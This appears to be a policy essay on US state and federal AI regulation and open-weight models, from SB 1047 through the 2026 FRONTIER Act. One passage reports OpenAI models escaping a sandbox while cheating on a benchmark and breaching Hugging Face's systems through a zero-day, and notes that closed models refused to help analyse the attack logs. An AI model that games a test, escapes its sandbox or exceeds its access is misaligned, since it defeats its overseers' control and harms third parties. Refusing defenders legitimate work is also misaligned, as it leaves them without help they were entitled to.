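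Some supporters were willing to see fewer models released. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Understanding AI that if SB 1047 stopped companies from publishing a model, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". Wiener said that the bill did not ban open-sourcing and that he supported open source. The two positions are compatible if the law stops only dangerous releases, but open-weight developers could reasonably suspect that some supporters would not mind if it stopped more.

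In an August letter, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face objected to the bill's vague terms, the burden of certifying derivatives, the power to change thresholds and a narrow definition of open source. After the legislature passed the bill, Mozilla's short statement mentioned only the power to change thresholds, and gave it as an example. Of the objectors who stayed opposed, Mozilla came closest to adjusting its objections as the bill changed.

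Mozilla worried that ordinary models would eventually exceed 10^26 operations and that the state would not have to raise the threshold as those models proved safe. NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet companies, also complained that it was unclear which models the bill would cover. Wiener had replied in July that any update would have to take account of current science and input from the open-source community. No agency could remove the $100 million cost requirement for new models, so small laboratories were at little risk. Anthropic had proposed a simpler solution, letting the agency raise the threshold but not lower it, but lawmakers left the agency free to do either. Anthropic's version would have met much of Mozilla's objection without weakening the bill much.

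A broader definition of open source would have achieved less. The three organisations wanted it to include models released with some legal or technical limits, which would probably have helped Llama qualify. But SB 1047 didn't exempt open-source models, so widening the definition would not have relieved anyone of a duty. The bill offered open source only representation, through an advisory committee and a seat on the board overseeing the rules. Andreessen Horowitz said that this was no protection at all, and that the committee's guidelines could only add to developers' burdens. It was right that a board seat does not reduce anyone's duties, but the committee could also have advised against new ones.

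Finally, some opponents objected to regulating models at all. R Street's coalition held that amendments could not change the bill's "fundamental problem", which was that it regulated model development. Democratic members of Congress from California raised similar objections. In a letter of 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), Zoe Lofgren noted advice that the government should monitor models with public weights but not restrict them for now. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats acknowledged "additional flexibility and clarity" in the amended bill but still found substantial problems with its "underlying construct".

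Mistral had made the same argument against the AI Act, where it also applied equally to closed models. People can hold it sincerely, but lawmakers could not have addressed it by changing a threshold or a liability standard. Anyone who held it would have opposed every version of SB 1047, so their continued opposition is not evidence of whether the open-source amendments were adequate.

Some of the language in the campaign against the bill was too general for any amendment to affect. In late June, Andreessen Horowitz published an open letter saying that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development and have a downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Lawmakers then rewrote the liability standard, removed the perjury penalty and added the $10 million minimum. In mid-September, an *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto repeated the sentence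 almost word for word.

### Support from people who publish models

Elon Musk, who backed the bill in August 2024, is the clearest example of a supporter with open-weight experience. His company xAI had published the weights of its Grok-1 model that March. However, Grok-1 was well below the bill's threshold, and xAI was keeping its newer models closed, so he was not endorsing limits on a release he was about to make.

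Some employees of open-weight companies disagreed with their employers. On 9 September, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter asking Newsom to sign the bill, according to Wikipedia's article. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, also endorsed it, though neither represented an organisation that depended on publishing weights.

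Organisations that responded to the bill usually welcomed parts of it but opposed it as a whole. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face praised its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. In August Wiener moved the project to the University of California, partly to support open-source research. This might have helped academic groups more than any change to the liability rules, since few of them could have spent $100 million on a model.

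### The veto

According to Bustamante, the Assembly passed the final bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate then approved the amendments by 30 to 9. While deciding whether to sign the bill, Newsom told a San Francisco conference on 17 September that he worried about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", as the law firm Covington & Burling reports. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) also quotes him on California's lead in AI: "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that."

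The veto message, twelve days later, does not mention open source, open weights or liability for modified models. Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models it covered. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

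Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI. He said state regulation specific to California might be justified, especially if Congress failed to act, provided that it rested on evidence.

Newsom's two main arguments have different implications for open-weight developers. A law focused on high-risk uses would put more responsibility on whoever deploys a model, as Mistral and the business groups wanted. But covering dangerous models of any size would remove the protection that SB 1047's thresholds gave almost every open-weight developer. Such a law might cover models like Kimi K2.5, which later outscored the original GPT-4 with about a quarter of its training compute and which SB 1047 would not have covered.

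Opponents celebrated the veto as a victory for open source. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng (2024) wrote "We won!" and credited LeCun and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, among others. Newsom's remarks in September make it plausible that their campaign influenced him, but he did not give their argument as his official reason. Meta told The Verge that the bill would have "broken the state's long tradition of fostering open-source development". It did not mention the dangers of smaller models, on which Newsom had based much of his case.

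## Positions on SB 53 and the state laws that followed it

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, but he left most of what critics had attacked in the first bill out of the second. *California's SB 53*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists the shutdown duty, the duties before training, the annual audits and the penalties tied to computing costs among the omitted provisions. SB 53 also creates no new liability for harm done with a model, as *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, stresses. But it has no exemption based on a model's licence. If open-weight companies opposed SB 1047 mainly because of downstream liability and the shutdown duty, they should have objected much less to SB 53 in 2025 than they did to SB 1047 in 2024.

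### What the expert report recommended

Fei-Fei Li, one of the three leaders of Newsom's expert group, had warned that SB 1047 would harm open-source development. The group published a draft report for comment in March 2025. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had launched, complained in its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* that the draft discussed open source only in connection with transparency and neglected its other benefits. The Alliance also cited the EU's exemption as recognition that open models perform as well as closed ones. This misreads the exemption, which is based on the models' transparency.

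The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* still discusses openness in its chapter on transparency. It says open models benefit innovation, competition, privacy and science, but may be easier for malicious users to misuse. It describes the EU exemption but does not propose one for California. The report also cites a 2024 index of 14 developers, in which those that published weights were more transparent on average, especially about how they built their models. It adds that publishing weights does not guarantee transparency.

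Three of the group's recommendations matter to open-weight developers, and SB 53 follows only one of them.

The experts wanted policymakers to focus on *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what people could already do with older technology such as search engines. SB 53 partly adopts this idea through its exclusion for public information, but it doesn't include a comparison with models people can already download, which would help open-weight developers most.

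The experts suggested tracking how people use AI through the companies that host models, which could periodically publish the number of downloads or queries. They reasoned that developers of open models are poorly placed to collect this information. SB 53 does not require hosts to publish these figures.

The group also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size because a small company can build an influential and risky model, and it gave DeepSeek as an example. Legislators still added the revenue test, which was better for open-weight startups than the group's advice.

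### Who registered a position

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than 50 supporters in its September 2025 analysis, including Anthropic, the University of California, labour unions and many AI safety groups. The opponents included the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) registered as "oppose unless amended". Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator do not appear on any of the lists.

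The main opponents had held the same positions in July, according to the committee's earlier analysis. Legislators then removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty, and limited several kinds of critical safety incident to cases where someone is harmed, but the groups were still listed as opponents. The committee warned that some of them might not have had time to respond to the amendments of 5 September, but CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet had, because their joint letter discusses the amended text.

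The letter thanks Wiener for improvements to the bill and requests five changes. The changes would make the bill cover risky models regardless of the developer's size and state that developers are not responsible for models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. They would also protect trade secrets better and leave whistleblowers to existing law. The fifth change would soften the penalties and give companies at least 60 days to correct a violation.

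Open-source models appear only in the second complaint. Legislators did not add the clarification, but it mattered much less than in 2024. Responsibility for a modified model could now mean publishing a transparency report, whereas under SB 1047 it could have meant paying damages.

The three groups' first complaint was that SB 53 focused on developers with over $500 million in revenue. They borrowed the experts' example of DeepSeek to argue that small companies can build dangerous models. Removing the revenue test could have hurt open-weight startups, because a startup that trained a model above 10^26 operations would have had the same duties as Meta. DeepSeek would still not have been covered, because training DeepSeek-V3.2 took only about 4% of that compute. The change made more sense for large companies, which cannot benefit from the revenue test and might prefer smaller rivals to bear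 the same costs, though the letter doesn't give this as a reason.

### What the companies said for themselves

Meta called SB 53 "a positive step" toward "balanced AI regulation" after Newsom signed it, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*. OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a path toward harmonisation with the federal government. Neither company had championed the bill. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, whose members include some of the large AI companies, had asked Newsom to veto it. This was a harder position for CCIA, which had earlier sought amendments.

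A company may welcome a signed law because it now has to comply with it, so the welcome can reveal little about whether the company supported the bill. Albergotti (2025) reports in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that OpenAI warned legislators before the vote on SB 53 that they could be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to a 1970 environmental law that Californians often blame for delaying housing. Within weeks of that article, OpenAI welcomed the signed law.

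Meta's softer tone on SB 53 is informative, but it cannot show that Meta cared most about the provisions on open weights. Meta had celebrated the 2024 veto of SB 1047 as a defence of open-source development, and it could have attacked SB 53 in the same terms. The removal of SB 1047's liability rules would explain why it did not. But OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed, softened its tone in much the same way, and both companies gained from lower penalties and lighter duties.

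Andreessen Horowitz remained critical of SB 53. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, told reporters that SB 53 "includes some thoughtful provisions that account for the distinct needs of startups". But he objected that it regulated "how the technology is developed", which he thought could squeeze out startups and entrench the biggest companies. In 2024 the firm had also attacked the shutdown duty, the penalty of perjury and responsibility for modified models. Those provisions were gone, and the firm's remaining objection could have been met only by abandoning rules for models altogether.

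McCune's prediction seems inconsistent with the law. Startups below the revenue limit have only the lighter duties, and a company that can pay for 10^26 operations can probably afford to meet them.

| Company or group | On SB 1047, 2024 | On SB 53, 2025 | Open source in the 2025 complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Opposed | "A positive step", after the signing | No complaint in the quoted remarks |
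| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Critical after the signing | Not in McCune's quoted statement |
| CalChamber | Opposed | Sought amendments | Part of one complaint out of five |
| Mozilla and Hugging Face | Objected together | No registered position | None on record |
| Y Combinator | Led a letter from startups | No registered position | None on record |
| Anthropic | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Endorsed | None |

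Mozilla's absence is striking because it had been so vocal the year before. Mozilla (2024) mentions appearances in Semafor, The Hill and the San Francisco Examiner, in addition to a statement to Newsom and the letter it sent with EleutherAI and Hugging Face. SB 53 addressed several of the objections in that letter. It left out certification of derivatives, and only the legislature can change its thresholds. It also revived the plan for CalCompute, which all three organisations had praised.

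Mozilla and Hugging Face did not endorse SB 53. They may have stayed silent because they were satisfied with the bill, or at least not worried enough to spend time on it, but they may also have been busy with other legislation. Their silence is evidence that SB 53 alarmed them less than SB 1047 had, but not that they agreed with it.

### From open source to conflicting state laws

The closest thing to a statement from Y Combinator's side comes from the American Innovators Network, a startup lobbying group reportedly backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. In the group's *"Little Tech" Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025), its director warned of "a patchwork of 50-state compliance regimes" and asked for a federal framework. She did not mention open source, although Y Combinator's letter in 2024 had warned of an effective ban on it.

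Albergotti reports a different complaint from an analyst writing for the Chamber of Progress, who said SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". That criticism is true of most disclosure laws and applies equally to open and closed developers.

Andreessen Horowitz's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* argues that startups and open-source developers are least able to avoid the burden of a patchwork of state laws, since they cannot easily keep their products out of one state or pass the costs on to customers. The firm wants states to regulate harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud. Its legal argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far a state may burden trade with other states.

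Differing state laws can pose a practical problem for open-weight developers. A closed developer can block customers in California, but a file on Hugging Face is available in every state at once, and people can repost it. If states restricted which weights a developer could publish, the strictest state would in effect set the rules for the whole country. SB 53 does not restrict which weights can be published. A developer can publish the required documents and release the same model everywhere, and small open-source developers have no duties under the law.

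Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, even though it said that the federal government was best placed to regulate frontier AI. It backed the state bill because it did not expect Congress to act in time. In its letter to legislators, it said that without the law, competition might push companies to cut back their safety programmes. As with SB 1047, Anthropic already did most of what the bill required.

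Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also put money into state politics. In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the Assembly, Meta announced a California political committee and planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on candidates who favoured lighter AI regulation. It announced a second committee, for other states, in September. Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a network of committees for state and federal elections that began with commitments of more than $100 million. In November the network named the first candidate it would oppose, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

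These sums were early commitments, not totals spent. They make Meta's praise for SB 53 look less like a change in its view of state regulation. They are weak evidence about positions on open weights, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also helped fund Leading the Future.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and that version was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It would have banned developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. As under SB 1047, open-weight developers would have had to decide whether a model was safe enough to release publicly.

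When provisions from SB 1047 returned, so did the objections to them. *How the U.S. One Big Beautiful Bill Will Shape AI Regulation*, which Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI published in 2025, called the requirements on model builders "ambiguous and unreasonable". It compared SB 1047's approach to holding a hammer's maker liable for what someone does with it. Critics attacked the text that revived a release ban in terms they mostly did not use against SB 53, which is some evidence that they meant what they said in 2024.

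The June text also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. At the price implied by SB 1047, $5 million buys 5×10^24 operations, slightly less than the estimate for Kimi K2.5. But the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A laboratory that trained only distilled models the size of Kimi K2.5 would have needed about 18 to reach that sum.

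The clause would therefore have mattered most to a company that trains a very large model, keeps it closed and publishes a smaller one distilled from it. SB 53 counts the smaller model as a frontier model only if its own training passes 10^26 operations, but the ban on risky releases in New York's June text could have applied to the smaller model as well.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from mid-2026, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as sharing a largely common framework. It mentions neither the release ban nor a separate test for distilled models, so the amendments probably removed the ban and may have removed the test.

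Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
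| Heavier duties | Above a revenue limit | Above a revenue limit | Above a revenue limit |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

The audits should not be much harder for open-weight developers than for closed ones. An auditor can check whether a company tested a model before release as it promised, and this does not require control over downloaded copies. Startups below the revenue limit do not need an audit, so if one of their models is dangerous, the public may learn less about it than about a similar model from Meta.

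The shorter deadline, three days instead of California's 15, is a bigger difference. After an attack, a closed developer can search its own logs, but an open-weight developer may first have to work out whether the attacker used its model, a modified copy or something else. CalChamber had already complained that companies might not know all the facts within 15 days. Three days would be tight for a developer relying on news reports, though this depends on how much it must know before the three days begin.

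New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep information about their ownership on file with a state agency. This requirement could affect a Chinese laboratory that grows large enough, but it applies to closed developers too.

### Early compliance and other California rules

Companies have had to comply with SB 53 since January 2026, but there is little evidence yet of how it affects open releases. xAI, which publishes the weights of some older models, published a frontier AI framework at the end of December 2025. The xAI models known to exceed the law's threshold of 10^26 operations were closed at release, so the framework offers little evidence of how a company would assess a frontier model it planned to release openly. No open-weight model has a reliable compute estimate above the threshold. Meta's softer tone therefore had little downside for its published models.

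Another California rule applies to sites that host model weights for download, rather than to developers. According to the developer blog The Build, from 1 January 2027 these sites may not knowingly carry a generative AI system that does not put the required machine-readable labels in its images, video or audio. The labelling law covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, but a 2026 bill, SB 1000, proposed removing that limit, which would extend the rule to far more of the models on Hugging Face.

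California legislators have also been willing to write a licence exemption. A 2025 law requires companies that provide operating systems to collect users' ages and pass an age range to apps. Volunteers who maintain versions of Linux, a free operating system, often have no user accounts they could use to collect ages. After they and others objected, legislators revised the rules to exclude anyone who distributes an operating system under terms that let people copy, redistribute and modify it.

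Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, uses this case to argue that duties should depend on what a developer knows and controls, and that openness should not by itself exempt a developer. The revision he praises is nevertheless an exemption based on licence terms. It solved the problem of the age law covering small volunteer projects, which SB 53's compute threshold already excludes whatever licence they use.

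## Open weights in US federal policy in 2026

In mid-July 2026 Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which it said rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reported that the announcement rattled investors and led policymakers in Washington to raise the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. Anthropic later referred to reports that some officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would have applied to the companies that download a model, whereas European and state lawmakers had argued about what a developer must do before and after publishing one.

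The Trump administration was divided over open weights. David Sacks, one of its AI advisers, championed them and warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said his agency viewed Chinese distillation of American models as intellectual property theft. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* points out that detailed safety standards for American models did not yet exist, so there were none to apply to Chinese models.

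A ban on use would also have affected people outside the dispute. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". In 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, had advised the government to collect evidence on open-weight models, compare it with specified thresholds, and restrict the models only if the risks proved significant enough. Banning the models within weeks of one company's announcement would have skipped most of those steps.

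### The letter of 24 July

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter to policymakers, published with 25 signatories a week after Kimi K3's debut. The table groups the signatories by main business, though several fit more than one row.

| Main business | First signatories |
|---|---|
| Developing AI models | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Mistral, Reflection |
| Social media and advertising | Meta |
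| Chips, computers and cloud services | Dell Technologies, Microsoft, Nvidia |
| Business software and AI products | Box, CrowdStrike, IBM, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx |
| Hosting or comparing models | Arena, Hugging Face |
| Investing in startups | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator |
| Advocacy and open-source software | American Innovators Network, The Linux Foundation, Mozilla |
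| Minerals | Mariana Minerals |

Many of the signatories had opposed earlier AI rules. Meta, IBM, Mozilla, Hugging Face, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had all objected to SB 1047, and two European companies, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, had asked the EU to pause its rules. Those two signed although the letter is about American leadership. Nearly all the signatories sell something that becomes more valuable when good models are cheap.

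The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. They expect this to strengthen competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as in models. Customers that hold the weights can also keep their data in-house and avoid depending on a single supplier. The signatories compare the choice facing the United States to the rise in the 1980s of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet.

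They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of released weights and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition, since defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They want narrow legal remedies against the unlawful copying of closed models through distillation, but no general restriction on the technique.

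The letter names no bill, threshold or exemption. As Shepard notes, it also does not mention China or Moonshot, so a company could sign it without defending anyone's right to use Kimi K3. Reflection, for example, wants to win over American companies that now use Chinese models, and a ban on those models would remove its main competition. The letter's vagueness probably helped it attract signatories. Microsoft reports more than 270 and has stopped adding names. The vagueness also makes the letter hard to use as evidence of what any signatory would accept, because it identifies no provision that lawmakers could amend to satisfy it.

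### OpenAI signs and Anthropic refuses

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first. Masnick (2026), who edits the technology blog Techdirt, says their absence quickly became the main story. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

OpenAI's signature on the letter is consistent with its earlier position, although Axios had reported two days before the letter came out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. In that report, an OpenAI spokesperson said that progress in Chinese models is "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. The warning that Axios attributes specifically to OpenAI concerned distillation. OpenAI also publishes its own open-weight model family, so it had never opposed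 open release as such.

OpenAI could sign the letter without contradicting those views, since the letter acknowledges risks and calls unlawful extraction from closed models a legitimate concern. The signature therefore reveals little about what OpenAI would support in a bill, and it did not commit the company to anything. OpenAI had told Axios that open source should operate within a national framework, but had not explained how that would work. Public attention changed between the warning and the signature, but no provision did.

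Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the letter in a statement on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought a ban on their use by American businesses would protect American AI companies from competition but do little for security, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

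Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. That danger does not depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and the worst case may be a model trained in secret for an army. He also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that models will not behave as their developers intended. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier in these respects, because developers lose control of the weights on release.

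Amodei proposes stricter controls on chips going to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. The testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons risks out of self-interest.

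Masnick criticized Anthropic's position on open-weight models under the headline "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". That is unfair to the testing proposal, which would not affect most open models and which a capable one could pass. The criticism is stronger against the other two measures, which are meant to slow down the Chinese laboratories that publish many of the strongest open-weight models. If those measures work, fewer strong open models will compete with Claude, even without a ban on open weights. Amodei would reply that the target is the Chinese state's access to powerful AI, and his case for chip controls does not depend on who publishes weights.

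Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest, because it sells access to closed models and has never released an open one. Still, its 2026 position resembles the one it took on SB 1047, when it argued that developers should investigate and prevent dangerous uses of their models. Weeks before the July letter, it also endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months. OpenAI endorsed a later version without that requirement.

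### Whether openness helps attackers or defenders more

The letter's signatories say that when everyone gets the same capable model, defenders can use it to detect and simulate attacks, while many independent teams look for vulnerabilities and fix them. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely that attackers will gain more.

Both sides could cite an incident from that same month. OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox (an isolated test environment) while trying to cheat on a benchmark. They exploited a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw with no fix yet, and got into Hugging Face's production systems. Commercial closed models refused for security reasons to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used open models on its own equipment.

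The incident is good evidence that keeping weights private does not make a model safe, and that refusals can hinder defenders at a bad moment. Nvidia made a similar point when it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, with SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and more than 25 other companies as founding members. The alliance wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

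The incident is weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models. The models that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, and if their weights had been public, anyone could have run them without a sandbox. Hugging Face needed a model that could read logs and wouldn't refuse to, and such a model may be well short of the frontier. A closed developer could also offer vetted security teams a version with fewer refusals. That would help a company that had signed up in advance, but a company in the middle of an attack would still depend on its supplier's approval.

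The comparison with open-source software has limits too. A programmer can read source code, find a mistake and publish a correction, and everyone who installs the update is safer. Researchers can test open weights, but they cannot read billions of numbers like code. Releasing a corrected model also does not stop an attacker who keeps the old one. Defenders can still repair the software that an attacker targets, and open models may well help them do so.

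Amodei's example is biology, where repair is slowest. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, and he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. Software companies can sometimes publish a fix within days, though many organisations are slow to install it, and no equivalent exists for a new virus. The difference in response times is real, but his argument also depends on a model giving an attacker substantial practical help. He presents this as a worry about future models and cites no experiment.

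The two sides may both be right about different dangers. Open models could favour defenders in routine cybersecurity but attackers in biology, in which case a single policy on open weights would be wrong for one of those fields.

Rigorous testing before release, which Amodei says should settle such questions, can settle only part of them. Evaluators can measure whether a model helps a novice plan an attack, especially if they test a version with its refusals removed, but testing the model cannot show how quickly hospitals will update their software or how soon a vaccine will reach people. A government would still have to decide how much help to attackers is too much.

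The signatories also say they want rigorous evaluation, but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is their main point of conflict with Anthropic. If a regulator waits for demonstrated harm from a closed model, the model can still be switched off. With open weights, copies will already be widespread by the time harm is demonstrated. However, a regulator that acts on predictions will sometimes block a model that would have done no harm, and nobody will be able to show that the decision was wrong.

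### The White House exemption

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the catastrophic risks of AI. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* explains that the order created a voluntary 30-day period for reviewing "covered frontier models" before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The government would use a classified benchmarking process to decide which models were covered.

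The White House reviewed the resulting framework with technology companies on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said the framework would focus on cybersecurity risks in the top American models and would not apply to open-weight ones. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) says the exemption covers open-weight models made by US companies and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Any account of the exemption's exact scope therefore relies on press reports.

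An exemption from the White House review matters only for frontier models, because the review covers no others. This is nearly the opposite of the EU's licence exemption, which ends when a model enters the systemic-risk tier.

| | EU open-source exemption | White House exemption, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| What a developer avoids | Documentation and, if based abroad, an EU representative | Voluntary cybersecurity review before release |
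| Most capable models | Not exempt | Exempt if open-weight |
| Licence conditions | Free and open licence, no monetisation | None reported |
| Legal status | Binding law | Voluntary and unpublished |

Meta's licence terms would probably disqualify it from the European exemption, but nothing reported about the American exemption would exclude it. The American exemption has limited practical value because developers could have declined the voluntary review anyway. It mainly spares open-weight companies the pressure to take part and the embarrassment of refusing.

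The apparent justification for the exemption is that open models are less capable, and Dahlkamp and colleagues note that these models did not yet match the top American systems. A capability threshold would already leave out weaker models, whatever their release terms, so the framework hardly needs an exemption for them. The exemption makes a difference only when an open model becomes capable enough to cross the threshold, which is when a review would be most useful.

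Earlier in the year, the federal government acted against Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after their release, and Anthropic's Mythos models were pulled from public use. The law firm Paul, Weiss warns that action after release will not always succeed, "particularly with open source models". Pre-release review gives the government one chance to spot a problem with open weights, but the reported framework would use it for closed models, which the government can still act against after release.

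One economic argument for the exemption is that customers will have more reason to choose Chinese models if American companies face delays that Chinese companies ignore. But this argument also applies to closed models, which the framework covers.

The administration's approach has since become stricter. Hashim writes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a newsletter of 4 December, that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The newsletter also reports a White House deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. It does not mention whether open-weight models are still exempt.

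### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in the House on 23 July, the day before the open letter. The bill uses California's compute threshold of 10^26 operations and contains no licence exemption. It then sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending, including those of affiliates, over the previous three years.

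| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Public report on each new or substantially modified model; incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly outside audit, registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

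An earlier draft used a revenue test of $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The spending test closes much of the gap that SB 53 leaves for well-funded startups. A company that spends $2 billion on AI over three years and earns $300 million escapes California's heavier duties but would be a large developer under the federal bill. If it earned only $40 million because it gave its models away, it would still have just the lightest duties. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin said in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the link to spending would keep the bill away from startups. That is true of ordinary startups, but the bill would still reach a startup with a billion dollars to spend and some sales.

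The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Anthropic had proposed the same rule for SB 1047.

The bill refers to open weights most directly in its definition of a "substantial modification". The term covers a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as "releasing a model weight", if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that offers a model above the threshold through an API and publishes the weights three weeks later, as Mistral did with the smaller-scale release of Large 4, would therefore probably owe two public reports. A large developer's second report would have to include any new risk assessment made under its safety framework. For a very large developer, the Under Secretary could also order an extra independent assessment.

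This rule is sensible because the developer's control over the weights changes between the two dates, even though the weights themselves do not. SB 53 leaves open whether a developer must report on a third party's fine-tuning. The definition settles that question, because it concerns changes in how the model is deployed and gives little support to such a duty.

Independent assessors would judge very large developers by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Critics of SB 1047 had asked whether a developer could defend an open release by pointing to its benefits. Under this test it clearly could, and cheaper access or better security research might count in its favour. The comparison would be difficult, though, because the benefits would be spread over millions of users, while the risk might be a small chance of an enormous loss.

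The security rules follow SB 53 in covering only nonpublic weights. The incident rules list unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, whereas SB 53 requires an injury or death. If a developer's licence forbids users to remove safeguards and a hobbyist removes them anyway, a literal reading would require the developer to report it within 72 hours of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it happened. The drafters probably had theft and tampering in mind. A developer could avoid the problem by using the MIT licence, which permits modification.

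### Emergency orders

Under the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Developers could ask for a quick hearing and go to court. Violations would cost up to $10 million per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

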